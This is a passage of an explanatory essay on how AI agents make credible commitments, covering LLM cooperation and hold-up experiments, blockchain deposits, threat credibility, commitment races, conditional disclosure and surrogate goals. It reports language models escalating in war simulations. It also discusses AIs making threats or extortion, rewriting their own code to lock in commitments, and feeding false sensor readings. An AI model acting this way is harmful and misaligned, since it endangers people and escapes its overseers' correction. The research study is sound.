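| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
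| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Reputation should have worked better in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 once, while mutual cooperation is worth 1 more per round than mutual defection. With an 80% chance of another round, future cooperation is worth up to 4, so cooperating can easily be worthwhile. But mutual defection is also stable, and the models were poor at rewarding good behaviour, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

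Contracts and mediation did best, but the experimenters' software enforced both. The mediator also had an easier job than Leskelä's arbitrator, because it made the moves itself and never had to judge anyone's intentions. Repetition needs no enforcement, and it reached 99% after better-scoring models had spread, which is the most encouraging result for systems without a court. However, the stakes were the same in every round, so the result doesn't test Leskelä's objection.

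Agents can also negotiate detailed contracts themselves. In the experiments of Wyse and colleagues, two players crossed a board of coloured squares and needed chips of the right colour to enter each one. Players could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but could break these promises. In some games they could first negotiate a binding contract. One type of contract became code that transferred the chips automatically. Another stayed in ordinary language, and a separate language model read the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading alone.

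Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* that a contract may be worth nothing if one side can get out of it. In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 on adapting a product for one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the adapted version. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing. If the buyer instead has an option to buy at $15,000, with no sale if it declines, it will buy the adapted product but not the ordinary one. The seller therefore adapts the product and earns $7,000. But if the buyer can decline the option and then make its own offer, the seller is unprotected again.

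Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game with instructions to maximise profit. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 288 games where the buyer could make a new offer. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change this pattern. The sellers had good reason to be wary, because when the researchers separately asked buyers what they would offer for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000.

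People behaved differently in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. Sellers invested in 91% of pairs with the binding option, 67% with the renegotiable one and 42% with no contract. Even a contract that the buyer could escape raised investment among people, but it did not among these models. Weak commitments that work between people may therefore fail between AI systems, such as instructions to a delegate that its principal can still rewrite.

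## Threats, promises and the risk of conflict

An agent whose intentions are hard to judge can use a device to carry out its commitment automatically. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if the country's leaders were dead. Leskelä cites it as a system that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. An enemy who knew about it wouldn't need to guess whether the Soviet leadership would retaliate. But the Soviet Union hardly mentioned it to outsiders, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent.

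### Automatic devices

An investment that can't be reversed can also make a threat credible. The company in the delegation example earns 10 as the only seller, 4 if it shares the market with a rival and 1 in a price war. If it first spends 4 on machinery that is useful only in a price war, where the machinery earns back its cost, the company gets 6 alone, 0 if it shares and still 1 in a war. It would therefore fight a rival that entered, so the rival stays out and the company earns 6 instead of 4. This commitment doesn't depend on a manager who could be bribed, but the machinery must be impossible to resell. If the company could get its 4 back, it would sell the machinery and share the market as soon as the rival entered.

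Blockchains, which Leskelä doesn't discuss, are the most developed automatic commitment devices for software agents. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that programs on blockchains already coordinate trading bots with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Most of the researchers worked for blockchain organisations. An agent can put a deposit under the control of such a program, which many computers run together so that no single owner can stop it. Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 9 to it and it could gain 20 by cheating. If it also deposits 12, which the program gives away if the agent cheats, it would lose 21 by cheating, more than it would gain.

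However, the program has to detect that the agent has cheated. It can detect payments on its own blockchain but not an attack on a data centre, so someone has to report the attack, and the agents must trust whoever reports it.

The operators of a blockchain can exploit it too. The operator who assembles the next block of transactions can see what others have committed to do and insert a transaction just before theirs. If an agent has committed to buying an asset, the operator can buy it first and resell it at a higher price. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to learn similar tricks, and to compete over who gets to propose a contract. In some experiments with learning agents, the proposer took nearly all the gains from cooperation.

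Cryptography might help establish whether an agent really uses the network it shows to others. The agent can attach to each output a proof that a particular network produced it. In 2023 this was possible for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but generating the proofs made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most devices instead relied on catching and penalising cheats, which works badly if an agent can gain more from a single betrayal than it would lose from any penalty.

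Leskelä doubts that automatic devices could support most agreements between AI systems. A device simple enough for everyone to check is usually too simple to express an interesting contract. It can also misfire, and Leskelä mentions that unusual weather has nearly caused accidental nuclear launches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to overrule the system but trusted it. More time for humans to intervene would make such accidents less likely but would also give an enemy more hope that someone will back down.

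Leskelä's remaining objection is that the intelligent agent behind the device could still build a real retaliation system, let everyone inspect it, and later feed false readings to its sensors.

### Are threats harder to make credible than promises?

Some commitments need the other side's consent. A contract binds nobody until all parties have signed it, but a country can build a retaliation system alone. Commitments can also be unconditional, like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, or conditional, like "I will cooperate if you do". Conditional ones are usually harder to set up, but they can achieve more. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma unconditionally promises to cooperate, the other still does better by defecting.

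Leskelä argues that if AI systems are opaque, it should be easier for them to make promises credible than threats. Others will believe an opaque system's commitments only after checking them, which may require the other side to study the system or help pay for an arbitrator. A trading partner will make that effort because it wants the deal, but the target of a threat has no such reason and can refuse to listen.

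Leskelä observes that human institutions work like this too. A kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if the ransom isn't paid. The kidnapper could still make a binding commitment in private, but if nobody believed it, it would only lead to a pointless murder. Simple automatic devices are the exception. They suit destructive threats, because the target can understand a bomb without helping anyone verify it, but they can't represent complex trade agreements.

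An arbitrator could strengthen the asymmetry by refusing to verify extortionate threats. Leskelä hopes for such a rule and thinks it would be in the agents' interests on average, since extortion destroys value. But the arbitrator would have to decide what counts as extortion. Threatening to buy elsewhere unless the price drops is ordinary bargaining, and threatening to attack is extortion, but a threat to cut off supplies that the other side needs to survive could be either. A strict rule might also prevent peaceful agents from proving that they would retaliate if attacked.

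Leskelä's argument leaves out how credible a threat needs to be. Suppose an AI system demands 10 and threatens harm of 1,000. If paying removes the danger, the target is better off paying whenever it thinks the chance of harm is above 1%. If the same system instead asks for 10 in advance and promises goods worth 15 in return, the buyer has to be at least 67% sure of receiving them. So a threat may work with far less credibility than a trade needs. This advantage is limited, because if threats with so little credibility worked, many agents would make them without meaning them, and targets would have less reason to believe any of them.

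The target may also want to help verify the threat. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the threat is real, it loses 50 on average by ignoring the threat and 10 by paying. If it can find out for certain, it needs to pay only when the threat is real, which reduces its average loss to 0.5. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 9.5 on checking. Leskelä's premise is more plausible before anyone has made a threat, because others have less reason to threaten an agent that is known never to check. But the agent must then stick to this policy when a threat arrives, and it has to make that commitment credible too.

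In other cases, an AI system may already have let others inspect it so that they would trade with it, and that inspection may also have revealed that it carries out its threats. Extortion often depends on a promise as well as a threat. Victims of ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, have little reason to pay unless they expect to get the data back, so they would willingly help the criminals prove that paying will restore it.

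The asymmetry is therefore most convincing for contracts and other mechanisms that need everyone's consent, and least convincing for general transparency, which is what Leskelä's definition of commitment ability describes.

### Commitment races

Agents that can commit may also end up fighting because each has bound itself to a different idea of a fair deal. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each would therefore like to bind itself before it learns what the others have done, which pushes agents to commit early, when they know least.

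Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about this briefly and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

These standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, but B has no use for more than 50. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 50. But A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, each considers the other a bully that it has committed to fight.

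Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems may have to commit before they are wise enough to foresee this, and that an AI could make a lifelong commitment simply by altering its code. Kokotajlo also assumes that AI systems will find it much easier than people to be credible, which Leskelä doubts. If Leskelä is right, winning a commitment race would gain an agent less, since a commitment that nobody believes has no influence. But agents that overestimated their own credibility might still race.

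In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from its rivals by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claimed that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

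Rational agents can make incompatible commitments. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each learns what the other has done only after a delay. Suppose they get nothing if their demands total more than 100%, and each demands 60% one time in three and 40% otherwise. A demand of 60% then gets 60% × 2/3 = 40% of the resource on average, the same as a demand of 40%, and no other demand does better. So neither has a reason to change, yet in one case out of nine both demand 60% and get nothing. Both demanding half would also be stable, but only if each expected the other to do so.

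### Partial improvements

Clifton and colleagues point out that no amount of credibility removes this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to. Conditional commitments could help. For example, both sides could agree in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands clash.

Clifton and colleagues also give three reasons why AGIs might not solve their other commitment problems in time. A system may fall behind its rivals in the time it takes to design a more transparent successor. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or examine each other. And some information may be impossible to condense into a form that others can check. If a civilisation's willingness to fight depends on a great many details, the only way to discover it may be to run resource-intensive simulations.

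Until these problems are solved, a modest improvement in credibility could be worse than none. Clifton and colleagues warn that greater credibility might embolden agents to make more threats and so increase the total damage. Suppose an agent can bind itself to a threat, gains 10 if the target gives in, and loses 5 if it has to carry out the threat. If only 30% of targets recognise the commitment as genuine and give in, the threat earns 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 on average, so nobody makes it. If 70% do, it earns 5.5 on average, and 30 out of every 100 threats are carried out. If all targets do, no threats are carried out, but extortion becomes widespread.

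Better commitments do little to prevent conflict when an agent likes conflict. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI system would be purely spiteful, but milder spite would still narrow the range of deals it prefers to fighting. Training could encourage spite if it selects agents for beating their opponents, since an agent can improve its relative score by harming others.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which AI agents controlled eight nations. All five language models they tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. This is evidence about how models behave in a crisis, but not about whether they can make each other believe a threat.

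### Revealing secrets on conditions

Strong commitments could prevent some wars that arise from private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and country 2 would win with probability 0.2 if weak and 0.6 if strong. War is then worth 10 to a weak country 2 and 50 to a strong one.

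If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2's army is strong, its best offer is 10. A weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 90, and a strong one fights, leaving country 1 with 30. That averages 78 for country 1, with a one in five chance of war, whereas an offer of 50 would always avoid war but leave it with only 50. A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack, so it refuses inspections and fights.

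Conditional disclosure can solve this problem. Country 2 commits to letting in the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to exploit the weak point and to accept a particular split. If a strong country 2 gets 60 and country 1 gets 40, each is 10 better off than in a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that commitments of this kind can make any efficient outcome stable, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it. Each player submits a device that discloses the player's information and follows the agreed plan if all the other devices match. If one player's device doesn't match, the other devices punish that player and disclose nothing to it.

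They also wrote a program that runs the other programs to see whether they cooperate, so it doesn't need an exact match. To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, each one has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes them do this at the same time. The drawback is that a cheat can gain up to *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 1% and a highest payoff of 100, this is about 2.

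The theorem assumes that commitments are binding and that players can't fake what they disclose. It shows only that peaceful outcomes can be stable, so players might still insist on different peaceful outcomes. To carry out the inspections, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose. But they caution that separately trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

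### Limiting the damage

Some proposals accept that agents will sometimes carry out threats and try to make this less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. An AI system adopts an extra goal of preventing something harmless, such as the simulation of clouds, and cares about it slightly more than about its original goal. An extortionist then does better by threatening to simulate clouds than by threatening the original goal. The AI is as willing to give in as before, so the extortionist loses nothing, but carrying out the threat now only produces simulated clouds.

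This fails if the AI privately considers the clouds unimportant and refuses to give in, because the extortionist will go back to threatening what the AI really cares about. So the AI has to show that its goals have changed, which again raises the problem of reading its mind. DiGiovanni suggests this might still be easier than proving how the AI would have bargained under other circumstances.

Surrogate goals and the simulated war mentioned earlier are both kinds of safe Pareto improvement. Neither requires the parties to agree on what is fair, so A and B could keep their demands for 67 and 50 units of energy.

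A safety net like this may tempt agents to demand more, so others may take part only if an agent's demands don't depend on whether the others take part. Even then, an AI could demand 60% from everyone, whether or not they take part, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that a certain rival would refuse to take part. The prospect of a simulated war would then have made a real war with that rival more likely. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents also need to rule this out.

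Most of these proposals require agents to verify commitments in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange. They find that determining whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

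In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni sets out how to test current models for such mistakes. DiGiovanni proposes starting with conversations, then moving on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to subagents. The tests would be meant to identify models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that misunderstand the other side's incentives. So far, current models seem to DiGiovanni mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.
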